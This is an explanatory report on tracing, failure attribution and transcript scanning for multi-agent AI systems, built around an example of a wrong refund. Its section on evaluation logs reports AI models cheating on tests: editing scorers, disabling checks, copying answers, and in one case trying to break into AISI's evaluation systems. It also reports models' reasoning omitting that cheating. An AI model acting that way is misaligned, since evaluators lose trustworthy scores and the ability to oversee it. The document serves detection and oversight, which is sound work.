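The format suits a conversation with one agent better than work shared among several. A message of type "user" can come from a person or another agent, so the payments agent's record might not show which of them asked for the refund. The format has no standard field for a trace identifier shared by several agents' records, although developers can add their own.

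A record's producer signs it with a private key that nobody else should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the record came from that signer and hasn't changed since it was signed. The draft also puts a short summary, including details such as the session's start time, outside the signed part so that people can sort records without opening them. The signature doesn't protect that summary, so a careful reader would compare it with the record itself. The signature also can't reveal changes made before signing.

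The signer can register the record with a transparency service, an outside organisation that adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. If the payments vendor registers its record on the day of the refund, the receipt gives independent evidence that the record existed by then. The vendor can't easily deny the record later or replace it with another version. But registration doesn't show that the vendor submitted all its records.

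The proposal is not yet a standard. The first version, from February 2026, and the second, from 31 August, are both Internet-Drafts, which Birkholz and colleagues describe as works in progress valid for at most six months. As of August, the part of the format that links lines of code to the agents that wrote them had not been tested on real sessions.

### Accurate records of false statements

Birkholz and colleagues warn that a valid signature doesn't guarantee that a record's contents are true. The records agent wrote "price paid: £480", so a log containing those words is accurate even though the price is wrong. Hashing and signing the log would preserve the mistake more reliably. The lookup shows the mistake, but if the order database might also be wrong, the auditor has to compare the lookup with the customer's original payment.

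An agent's written reasoning needs even more care. It can look like an explanation of an action, but Birkholz and colleagues note that it may differ from the process that produced the action. Suppose the records agent wrote, "I checked the order twice, and the price was £480." The trace can disprove both claims, because it shows one lookup and a price of £48, but it can't show why the model produced £480. The model may have misplaced a decimal point or picked up a figure from elsewhere in its prompt, and the written reasoning might mention neither. An engineer could test the second explanation by removing that figure and rerunning the step many times.

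Some model providers encrypt the reasoning, so the auditor can't read it in the signed record unless the provider agrees to help.

Recording from outside the agent doesn't make the agent's explanations more reliable. *Hearsay* found that most of what examiners cited from the independent ledger was the agent's own words, and the ledger could show only that the agent had said them. AgentSight's second model has a similar weakness because its input includes the text that passes between the agent and the agent's own model.

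## MAST and Who&amp;When: finding which agent caused a failure

Even with a complete and unaltered record of the refund, somebody has to read it and decide which agent was at fault. This job, called failure attribution, means finding the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. People can do it by hand, for instance by replaying a run from a saved checkpoint, but it is slow. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, needed about 62 hours to label 170 failed runs. Language models can now do part of the job, and their scores have risen quickly since 2025, but they still identify the wrong step in about half of short runs and two thirds of longer ones.

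### MAST: fourteen ways to fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied what kinds of failure occur. They collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company, and Magentic-One, a general-purpose assistant from Microsoft.

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, expert annotators read 150 of the traces closely, noted the problems they saw, and grouped similar ones together instead of starting from a fixed list. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three groups.

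| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task's instructions, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking the result badly or not at all |

These are shares of the failures found, not of the runs, and one run can contain several failures. They also depend on the frameworks the researchers chose and the models of the time.

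Categories are useful only if different people apply them in the same way. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

`kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

Suppose two people read 100 traces and mark whether each one contains a bad check. Both say yes to 20 and no to 70, and they disagree about 10, with each person saying yes to five of those. They agree on 90% of the traces. But each said yes a quarter of the time, and random answers at that rate would agree on 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5% of traces. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.73. The MAST annotators reached 0.88, which is high.

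MAST fits teams less well when each agent keeps its own private context. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that all of MAST's traces came from agents that shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Three of MAST's failure modes, including lost conversation history, don't arise between agents with private contexts. Other failures occur only between such agents, for example when one never discovers that another could have done the task. If the shop rents its payments agent from a vendor, it should expect some failures that MAST doesn't list.

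MAST also describes a run as a whole. It would probably classify the refund failure as a missing check, because nobody compared the refund with the order record. The shop would learn what kind of weakness it has, but not which agent to look at.

### Who&When: the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for identifying which agent caused a failure and when. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. A program assembled the teams of agents in 126 of the runs, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, which people designed by hand. The Magentic-One runs are harder because some have as many as 130 steps.

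For each failed run, experts marked the decisive error, defined as the earliest step where a correction would have led the run to succeed. They chose it by reading and discussing the logs rather than rerunning the agents, so the "correct" answers are opinions about what would have happened.

Zhang and colleagues had models read the logs in three ways.

- **All at once.** The model gets the whole log and names an agent and a step.
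- **Step by step.** The model reads one step at a time, decides after each whether the decisive error has occurred, and stops at the first yes.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the error, then splits that half again until one step is left.

Each method has a weakness. A model that reads a long log all at once can miss the important step. A step-by-step search ends too soon if the model wrongly flags an earlier step. A search that repeatedly halves the log can't find the right step once the model picks the wrong half.

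The best scores among these three methods were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the exact step.

### Why the agent is easier to name than the step

Written as a log in the style of Who&When, the refund has seven steps:

1. The coordinator asks the records agent for the price of order 7731.
2. The records agent looks up the order and gets "kettle, paid £48".
3. The records agent answers "price paid: £480".
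4. The coordinator asks the payments agent to refund £480.
5. The payments agent sends £480.
6. The payments agent reports that it has sent the refund.
7. The coordinator tells the customer.

Correcting step 3 would have led to a refund of £48. It would also have worked if the coordinator had checked the order at step 4 or the payments agent had queried the amount at step 5. Step 3 is the earliest of the three, so it is the decisive error.

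A model may correctly identify the records agent as the one that confused the price but wrongly name step 2, where the price first appears. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) calls agent accuracy the coarser measure because any step by the right agent counts as correct. Random guessing has a one in three chance of naming the right agent and a one in seven chance of naming the right step. If the records agent had first searched through 40 old orders, there would still be three possible agents but nearly fifty possible steps.

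Models also tend to blame the step where an error becomes visible. Many of the GPT-5.1 answers reviewed in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) named a later step in the same chain of errors, such as the one that submitted the final answer. In the refund run, the equivalent mistake would be to name step 5, which is the wrong step and belongs to the wrong agent.

A log may lack the information needed to identify the step that caused a failure. Who&When's logs show what each agent wrote but not everything it received. If the refund log left out the lookup's result, nobody could tell whether the database had supplied the wrong price or the records agent had misread the right one.

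### The best results of 2026

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of methods tested on Who&When without access to the correct answer to the task. The figures come from two papers described below, each of which compares its own method with older ones.

| Method and model | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Automatic: agent | Automatic: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
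| All at once, GPT-4o | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| All at once, Opus 5 | 50.0 | 22.4 | 67.2 | 46.4 |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| Adaptive Influence Graph, Opus 5 | 63.8 | 29.3 | 71.2 | 55.2 |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

On the automatically assembled teams, GPT-4o did worse than random guessing at naming the step. Anthropic's Opus 5, reading the same kind of log in the same way, got 46.4%. A large part of the progress therefore comes from newer models rather than cleverer methods. Some of it may also come from newer models having seen the benchmark in training, because Who&When has been public since May 2025.

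Most newer methods first work out how information moved between the agents. CHIEF does this with a fixed hierarchy of tasks and steps. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) lets a model choose the structure separately for each run. The model groups steps into nodes and notes what each working agent received and produced. It then links steps to record what a later one took from an earlier one and how that went wrong, which a span's parent link doesn't show. For the refund, a link from the records agent's answer to the coordinator's request would carry the figure £480, with a note that it made the refund ten times too large.

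A second model then reads the graph. It starts near the failure and follows the links backwards, but blames an earlier step only if the original log shows that the error was already there. In the refund run, it would go from the payment to the coordinator's request, then to the records agent's answer. The lookup shows £48, so the search would stop at the answer.

Bakish and colleagues added these parts one at a time. With Opus 5 on the automatic runs, grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised step accuracy from 46.4% to 48.8%, and adding links raised it to 52.0%. The full method reached 55.2%, ahead of the 51.6% that the RAFFLES method achieved in 2025. Grouping alone helped weaker models far more, raising Sonnet 4 from 20.6% to 48.4% without changing the words in the log. A team using a cheaper model could gain a lot from better formatting.

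The full method helped most with errors that came late in a run. Sonnet 4's accuracy on failures at step 5 or later rose from 10.8% with the raw log to 40.5% with the full method. Of its wrong answers from the raw log, 76% still named the right agent.

In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe EMFA, which also traces information backwards from the failure. It then reads forwards and marks where an error enters, spreads or is corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep repeating something that doesn't work. Together, the two searches produce at most four candidates, and a model judges whether fixing each one would have prevented the failure. Without the loop search, step accuracy on the automatic runs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

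EMFA has the highest step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs, but it leads the next best methods by only two runs out of 58. Liao and colleagues don't compare it with Adaptive Influence Graphs, which came out two months earlier and scores higher on the automatic runs. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method that removes irrelevant steps from the log before an existing method analyzes it. The best combination of the two identified the correct agent in 72.3% of runs and the correct step in 50.0%, but these figures pool two sets of runs, so they don't fit into the table.

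A near miss can still help an engineer, who will probably read the steps around the one a model names. Bakish and colleagues report that their method came within three steps of the right answer in 84% of the automatic runs. However, three steps either way is a window of up to seven steps, which narrows the search only a little because most of these runs are not much longer than that. The same window would help much more on a run of 100 steps, but the published figures don't cover the long runs.

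### AgentRx and TRAIL: evidence and other errors

Barke and colleagues built AgentRx to give a reason for its answer as well as a step number. It writes rules that should hold during the run, based on the tools' specifications, any company policy and what has happened so far, then checks each step against them. In one example, a shopping agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx recounts the options in the tool's reply, finds a different number and saves the mismatch as evidence. A model then reads the broken rules and the run and chooses the step. For the refund, a rule that the reported price must match the lookup would fail at step 3, and the evidence would show both £48 and £480.

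AgentRx looks for the first failure from which the agents don't recover. The table compares it with GPT-5 reading the same runs without being told which rules were broken or given AgentRx's checklist of failure types. The AgentRx figures are from its best settings for each group of runs.

| Failed runs | Median steps | GPT-5 alone | With AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
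| Cloud-service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from MAST and Who&When | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The paper's headline result is a 75% relative improvement over an adapted version of the Who&When method. Over GPT-5 alone, the gain is 2 to 13 percentage points. A simple version of AgentRx costs about 18 cents per run, compared with 5 cents for the model alone, so the shop could easily afford it for disputed refunds.

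The evidence can also be misleading. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator proceeded as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked a much later step, because the block was a real problem and easy to detect. Someone who read only the reported violation would fix the filter problem and miss the orchestrator's earlier error.

Barke and colleagues found 295 failures in 44 Magentic-One runs, nearly seven per run, so naming one step per run leaves out many failures. TRAIL, a 2025 collection of annotated agent traces, helps by using 20 error categories that can apply anywhere in a trace. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) tested a panel of four models on 117 TRAIL traces. One round of discussion among the models raised their agreement with human experts from a kappa of between 0.40 and 0.73 to between 0.65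 and 0.76, depending on how many votes a category needed. However, this measures agreement about broad types of error, which is easier than finding the exact step.

### Planting a fault whose location is known

A tester can avoid relying on experts' opinions by causing the failure on purpose. AEGIS, for example, inserts errors into successful runs. AgenTracer also alters chosen steps, so its developers know which step was decisive. An attribution method then has to find the planted error.

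In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a general tool, `llmmas-otel`. It adds OpenTelemetry spans to an existing team of agents and can inject faults at the same points. It can delay, drop or shorten a message between agents, make a tool time out, or replace a model's answer with a malformed one. The affected span stays in its usual place in the tree but gets an extra attribute, `llmmas.fault.injected`, so an engineer can compare a normal run with a faulty one and see where they start to differ.

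The published tests use only delays. Seyedghorban and colleagues ran 30 programming tasks five times under each condition, adding a one-second pause to either a model call or a message between two agents. They then divided the extra running time by the length of the pause.

| System | Pause in a model call | Pause in a message |
|---|---|---|
| Small demonstration with two agents | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| ChatDev | 48.1 (median 13.9) | 59.2 (median 6.6) |

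In ChatDev, a one-second pause came with an average slowdown of nearly 50 seconds or more. Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as a small fault growing as it passes through the team. But a pause doesn't change what any message says, and ChatDev's agents can take a different path each time they run. The large gap between the averages and the medians suggests that a few very slow runs explain much of the result. Separating the effect of the pause from normal variation between runs would require knowing how much ChatDev's running time varies without an added pause.

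Planted faults have limits as a test of attribution. The agents may notice a fault and recover, in which case it isn't decisive, so the tester has to check that the unaltered runs succeed and the altered ones fail. The tester must also remove the fault attribute from the trace before handing it over, because it gives away the answer. Many planted faults are also easier to spot than natural ones. A timeout raises an error, while a wrong price of "£480" looks like any other price. To test for that kind of mistake, the shop could add its own fault to `llmmas-otel` that multiplies a price by ten. For a fairer comparison, *BLADE* (2026) uses Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with both natural and planted failures.

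Tests with known answers also matter for the scanners in the next section, which search transcripts for particular behaviour.

### When several agents could have prevented the harm

Suppose two engineers review the refund. One blames step 3, because the records agent misread a clear record. The other expects any model to misread something occasionally and blames step 4, because a coordinator should never request a payment without checking it. They agree about every fact in the log but disagree about how a refund should be run.

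*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement over which step caused a failure is normal, so a benchmark with one right answer per run is flawed. Three experts independently labelled every step of 289 failed runs, and they differed over which steps caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. The paper keeps all their answers and ranks the steps by how many experts chose them. Models asked the same question several times gave answers that covered many of the experts' different views. The paper concludes that the low scores on Who&When come mainly from the benchmark and not from the models.

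Disagreement among experts doesn't explain all of the models' errors on Who&When. A model that blames the payments agent for following an instruction is probably wrong. Accuracy has also risen sharply with the labels unchanged, so the older models were worse at the task. But because experts disagree, nobody should expect scores near 100%, and a small difference between two methods may reflect whose opinion the labels record.

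A more precise question can remove some of the disagreement. In one run from Who&When, Barke and colleagues found that the orchestrator had recovered from the marked error by switching to a different agent. The run could no longer recover after an agent later invented a file path, so their rule about recovery picks that later step. Three of their annotators also agreed closely on a sample of 30 runs, with an average kappa of 0.89, although they used shared categories and guidelines. Such agreement doesn't show that the chosen step is the only one that mattered.

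The rule of one decisive error can give odd results when there are two faults at once. Suppose the shop uses two records agents, both misread the records and report £480, and the coordinator always accepts the higher figure. Correcting either answer alone doesn't change the outcome, so neither misreading is a decisive error under Who&When's definition, and the blame passes to the coordinator.

### Audita: degrees of cause, and duties

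*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) makes a separate finding for each agent instead of naming a single culprit. It starts from signed messages in a tamper-evident log. Each message lists the earlier messages that the sending agent acted on, so the agents themselves record the links between them, rather than a model guessing the links later.

Audita first sets aside any message whose effect never reached the outcome, such as a payment request that the bank rejected. It grades the rest by asking what would have had to change to prevent the harm:

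`responsibility = 1 / (|X| + |W|)`

Here `X` is a smallest set of messages that, if changed, would have prevented the harm, and `|X|` is its size. `W` is the set of any other messages that the test has to hold fixed. An agent's grade is the highest that any of its messages earns. In the original refund run, changing the message from the records agent, the coordinator or the payments agent would have been enough on its own, so each agent gets a grade of 1. The grades needn't add up to 1. With two mistaken records agents, both answers would have to change, so each gets 1/2.

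The grades alone would treat the payments agent like the records agent. Audita therefore also asks whether each agent broke a duty that the operator had registered. With invented duties, the refund would look like this:

| Agent | Grade | Registered duty | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records agent | 1 | Report the price shown in the lookup | Caused the harm and broke a duty |
| Coordinator | 1 | Read the order record before requesting a refund | Caused the harm and broke a duty |
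| Payments agent | 1 | Pay the amount that the coordinator requests | Caused the harm but broke no duty |

If the shop had never given the coordinator that duty, Audita would clear the coordinator for the same run. In Du and Chen's tests, changing only the duties changed who was culpable in 69.8% of cases. The operator who writes the duties has great influence over the verdict, so an auditor should check when the shop wrote them and whether they were reasonable.

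Du and Chen prove that Audita never finds an agent culpable if it kept its registered duties. This holds even if other agents conspire against it. They could agree to cause harm only when the victim sends a certain message, which would make the victim a genuine cause, but they couldn't make it break a duty. Deleting evidence doesn't produce a clean acquittal either, because Audita reports the gap and who wrote the missing message. The guarantees depend on three assumptions:

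- Someone can rerun the agents exactly, with fixed models and settings. A shop that uses a model on another company's servers usually can't, and gets only statistical evidence from repeated runs.
- The agents influence one another only through recorded messages. A figure passed through a shared notebook would escape the analysis.
- Nobody has stolen a signing key.

Du and Chen also prove that when honest mistakes are possible, no test based only on the record can both clear every agent that kept its duties and catch every wrong answer that caused harm, whatever else is assumed. For example, if the order database had listed the wrong price, the records agent could have reported it faithfully and kept its duty.

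Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of agents solving school maths problems with planted faults. Audita's verdicts were a distance of 0.159 from the true degrees of responsibility, compared with 0.589 for a model acting as judge. On over a thousand simulated robot accidents, Audita made no errors. However, the "true" answers use the same definitions of cause and duty that Audita computes, so these results mainly show that it computes them correctly. They don't show that a court or an insurer would accept those definitions.

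In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita identified no culprit, while the language models named one every time, even when the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. An auditor who asks a model "which agent caused this?" should expect a name even when there is no culprit.

### What the shop can do with an answer

The best repair may be at a different step from the one that caused the failure. Rewriting the records agent's instructions might make misreadings rarer, but the automatic check of each refund against the order price, suggested earlier, would stop this misreading and many others, whichever agent made them. An engineer can therefore use an uncertain attribution as a place to start reading, since a wrong guess wastes only some time.

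Deciding who should bear the £432 loss is a separate question. Bakish and colleagues warn against treating their method's output as a definitive assignment of blame, and Du and Chen offer theirs as an input to human and legal judgment. An agent can't repay the money, so the choice is between the shop, the payments vendor and perhaps the company that supplied the model. Their contracts may matter more than the trace. If the vendor promised only to pay whatever amount the shop requested, anyone relying on a verdict of "payments agent, step 5" would blame a company that did what it had agreed to do.

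## Inspect Scout: connecting traces to evaluation frameworks

Failure attribution starts with a run already known to have gone wrong. The shop may instead have 10,000 refund runs without knowing which contain mistakes. Organisations that test AI models have the same problem with their test transcripts, and the search tools they have built also work on traces from live systems.

### Inspect: task, agent, scorer and log

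An evaluation framework is software that runs an AI system on set tasks, scores it and stores the logs. *Inspect* is an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, first published in 2024. It now comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations, according to AISI, and can also test outside agents such as Claude Code.

The shop could use Inspect to test its refund team before trusting it with real money. The test would have four parts:

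- The task brings together a dataset, a way of attempting it and a way of scoring it. Each row of the dataset, called a sample, has an input ("Please refund order 7731") and a target (£48).
- The agent works on the input. Here that means the coordinator and its two helpers, connected to a copy of the order database and a pretend bank.
- The scorer compares the result with the target. It can match text, run code or ask a model to grade the answer. For a refund, it could read the amount from the pretend bank's ledger.
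- The log keeps each sample's messages, tool calls and score, and a viewer displays them.

A trace from the live system doesn't contain the right answer. An Inspect log does, so a program can count the failures.

### What a score can hide

If the team passes 92 of 100 refund samples, the shop still doesn't know what happened in the other eight or whether all 92 passes were legitimate. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of scores that misled people.

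Some scores were too high because the agents cheated by finding answers in blog posts, copying a later version of the code from a project's history, or editing the scoring program. In the shop's test, the records agent might find the file of targets and copy £48 from it without reading the order.

Other scores were too low. An agent may lack a tool it needs, or refuse a task it could do, and the scorer counts both as failures. The scorer can also have bugs, and one made a benchmark underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. When Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents, they found errors and ambiguities in the tasks. These had lowered a measure of consistency by nearly 50%. The measure counts only tasks that an agent solves in all five attempts.

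Small and serious failures also get the same score. If the correct refund is £48, refunds of £47 and £480 both fail, but the second costs the shop an extra £432. The paper's examples include agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

UK AISI looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a simulated system. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, reported that all five models tested tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it, so somebody has to check the actions themselves.

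In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly and made it impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The model's score did not reflect this behavior, because an agent that gave up after five minutes would have earned the same score.

### What CAISI found in its own transcripts

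The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, searched its past evaluations for runs that succeeded by cheating. Hamin and Edelman published the results in late 2025. The percentages are shares of all runs, and CAISI treats them as lower bounds.

| Benchmark | What the models did | Runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security challenges) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
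| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up or installed a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

Even small rates like these can distort a score substantially. If models had solved 20% of the CVE-Bench tasks, for instance, cheating would account for nearly a quarter of the successes.

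CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a search tool it built on top of Inspect because it had too many transcripts to read by hand. Three language models read each transcript along with a list of known ways to cheat, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10 for any cheating it found and cited the relevant messages. CAISI counted a case as cheating when the average confidence was at least 5.

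The early versions deliberately flagged far too much, including every internet search, so that people could review the results and narrow the rules without missing a whole type of cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the models also wrongly flagged unusual but legitimate solutions until CAISI told them the intended solution. The shop could help its scanner in the same way by giving it the price from the order database.

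CAISI had never told the models not to look up Cybench walkthroughs, so some of the "cheating" broke no rule they had seen. CAISI's definition of cheating depends on whether the result measures the intended skill, not on whether the model disobeyed. CAISI has since clarified its instructions, which also reduced false alarms, and now runs its coding tests without internet access.

### Scanning refund runs with Inspect Scout

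AISI worked with Meridian Labs, which develops evaluation software, on Inspect Scout (or Scout), a general tool for such searches that came out in December 2025. In Scout, a scanner is a program, often a language model, that searches transcripts for a defined behaviour. The shop could use one to find refunds that exceed the price paid. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses Scout to look for cheating, deliberate underperformance and broken test environments, as its *Running Scout Scans* shows.

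**1. Importing the traces.** Scout reads Inspect logs directly. Meridian Labs' *Sources* lists importers for Phoenix, LangSmith, Logfire, Weave and Claude Code, and its overview, *Inspect Scout*, also lists MLflow. Langfuse is on neither list, so a shop that uses it would probably have to write its own converter. A shop can filter by date or tag to import only refund runs.

**2. Write the scanner.** The simplest kind searches for set words or patterns. Another kind puts a question to a language model:

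```python
@scanner(messages="all")
def excessive_refund():
    return llm_scanner(
        question="Was the refund larger than the price "
                 "shown in the order lookup?",
        answer="boolean",
    )
```

The answer can also be a number, a category or a set of fields. If the amounts are always in the same place, the shop should write a custom scanner that compares them in code, which is cheaper and won't misread £48.

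**3. Run it.** One command starts the scan:

`scout scan refund_scanner.py -T ./refund-runs --model openai/gpt-5`

Scout reads up to 25 transcripts at once by default and can resume an interrupted scan.

**4. Checking the scanner against human labels.** An employee reads some of the transcripts and records the right answer for each in a spreadsheet. Scout compares the scanner's answers with these labels and shows the percentage that match, as Meridian Labs' *Validation* explains. That percentage can be very misleading for rare mistakes, as a calculation below shows.

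**5. Read the results.** Scout saves the answers in a table, with the scanner's explanation and references to the messages it relied on. A reviewer can open those messages in the viewer. By default, Scout continues when it fails to scan a transcript, and the user can retry the failures or ignore them. Before the shop reports that it found no other wrong refunds, it should check how many transcripts Scout scanned successfully.

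A scorer grades every sample, whereas a scanner often reports only the transcripts where it finds something. Inspect can run scanners as each sample finishes, or the user can run them later on old logs, according to UK AISI's *Scanners*. Inspect can also use a scanner as an extra scorer, so a report on the refund team could show its pass rate beside the share of runs in which it cheated.

### Several agents and very long runs

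A Claude Code session may involve several subagents working at once and tens of millions of tokens. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* describes how Scout divides up such a run. When the developer turns on the `timeline` option, Scout arranges the events into a tree and scans each agent's conversation separately.

A depth setting controls how far down the tree the scanner goes. With a depth of 1, it reads only the coordinator's conversation, where the price is £480 throughout, so it would miss the mistake. With the default setting, it also reads the records agent's conversation, where "paid £48" comes just before "price paid: £480".

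Scanning agents separately can miss duplicated work, as when two of Anthropic's research agents repeated each other's search. Scout doesn't combine its results for each agent, so finding this kind of problem requires a custom scanner that compares conversations.

Scout also skips what it considers helper agents, which answer once and have their own instructions. Meridian Labs gives the examples of a model that writes titles and one that checks commands. If the shop added an agent that approves or rejects each refund in a single answer, Scout might skip it too, although an auditor would particularly want to read those answers. The function that prepares messages for a scanner also leaves out system messages by default, so the scanner would not see a spending limit that the shop wrote in one.

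Long conversations cause a different problem. Some agents summarise earlier messages to save space, but Scout reassembles the full conversation by default. If the result is too long for the scanning model, Scout splits it into segments that each fill at most 80% of the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once). The model answers the question separately for each segment, so it may miss the mistake if the lookup is in one segment and the refund is in another.

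Scout combines the segments' answers by a rule that depends on their type. A yes-or-no scanner returns yes if the answer for any segment is yes. If the scanner wrongly flags 2% of segments, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of clean runs that have ten segments (1 − 0.98¹⁰). When an answer has several fields, Scout keeps only the last segment's answer by default, so a refusal at the start of a long run could be missing from the results. The developer can change either rule.

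### The joint paper and its refusal scanner

Staff at AISI, CAISI, METR and four other organisations turned their experience into a guide. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend this order of work:

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. Put the logs into a database and remove incomplete runs.
3. Read some of them.
4. Turn the general question into one about signs that a scanner can detect.
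5. Build the scanner.
6. Check it against human labels.
7. Use the results, either to fix a problem or as data for further research.

Their main example began with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench. They had run its 40 hacking challenges ten times each, for a total of 400 samples. They read some transcripts and found that the agent sometimes declined a step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They tried searching for words such as "sorry", but models refused in too many different ways. They then used a language model to sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying no) and persistent refusal. In early trials, the scanning model sometimes tried to solve the challenge instead of classifying the transcript, so they clarified its instructions.

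Dubois and colleagues report that the scanner chose the right category 99.0% of the time. On the simpler question of whether the agent refused, it had an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines two measures and has a maximum of 1:

- precision, the share of flags that are right
- recall, the share of real cases that the scanner finds

`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

These results are close to perfect, but they may not carry over to other scanners, because refusals are easier to recognise than behaviours such as subtle cheating. A single researcher on the project labelled the transcripts. After seeing the results, the team changed the definition of an indirect refusal and tested the scanner again on the same labels, though a fresh set would have been a better test. The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanner but gives scores for Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model was tested.

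The new definition counts an agent as refusing if it abandons a task and claims that the task can't be solved. On AISI's impossible task, an agent that honestly reported the problem would have counted as refusing. Evaluators should therefore look for broken tasks before they count refusals.

Dubois and colleagues list several questions that nobody has answered well, including how many labels a scanner needs, how much its results vary when run twice on the same log, and how quickly it gets worse as transcripts get longer.

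### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 100 of the shop's 10,000 transcripts contain a wrong refund. A scanner finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct refund | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flags are right, a precision of 31%. The false alarms outnumber the real cases because there are 99 times as many correct refunds as wrong ones.

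The scanner still saves a lot of reading. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, 2025) studied 6,390 transcripts, many of them over 10,000 words long. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word transcript takes 40 minutes to read. If the shop's transcripts were that long, reading all of them would take about 6,700 hours, and reading only the flagged ones would take 192 hours. References to the relevant messages would shorten that further. But about seven in ten flags are false alarms, and reviewers who keep dismissing them may start dismissing flags without checking, as people do with permission prompts.

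The shop could not detect any of this from the percentage of matching labels. The scanner is right for 97.9% of the transcripts, while a scanner that never flags anything would be right for 99%.

A validation set can also make precision look much better than it is, because evaluators often include extra examples of rare behaviour to have enough to test. If the shop labelled 100 wrong refunds and 100 correct ones, the same scanner would make 92 flags, 90 of them right, giving a precision of 98% and an F1 score of 0.94. On the full 10,000 transcripts, its F1 score is 0.46. The shop should therefore estimate precision from the transcripts it actually scans, for example by checking a random sample of the flags.

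Missed cases are harder to measure. The 9,712 transcripts without a flag contain only ten wrong refunds, so a random sample of 500 has a 59% chance of containing none of them. The shop would have to read about 2,500 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Comparing refunds with the bank's ledger would be quicker.

How much these errors matter depends on the purpose. Kirgis and colleagues advise people looking for rare, serious incidents to worry most about missed cases, since a person can check the flags. Estimating how often something happens takes more care. If the shop just counted flags, it would report that 2.9% of refunds were wrong, nearly three times the true rate.

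A second scanner could reread the 288 flagged transcripts. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would leave 85 flags, 81 of them correct, but the number of missed wrong refunds would rise from 10 to 19. In practice, language models tend to make similar mistakes, so the second scanner would probably remove fewer false alarms than this.

### Sending Inspect runs to MLflow

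Test results can also go in the other direction, from the evaluation framework to a trace platform. Sinha, in *Tracking and Debugging AI Safety Evaluations with Inspect AI and MLflow*, describes `inspect-mlflow`, a package that does this. After the user installs it and changes two settings, each Inspect evaluation also appears in MLflow as a tree of spans. Each sample has its own branch, with spans for the agent's work, its model and tool calls, and the scoring.

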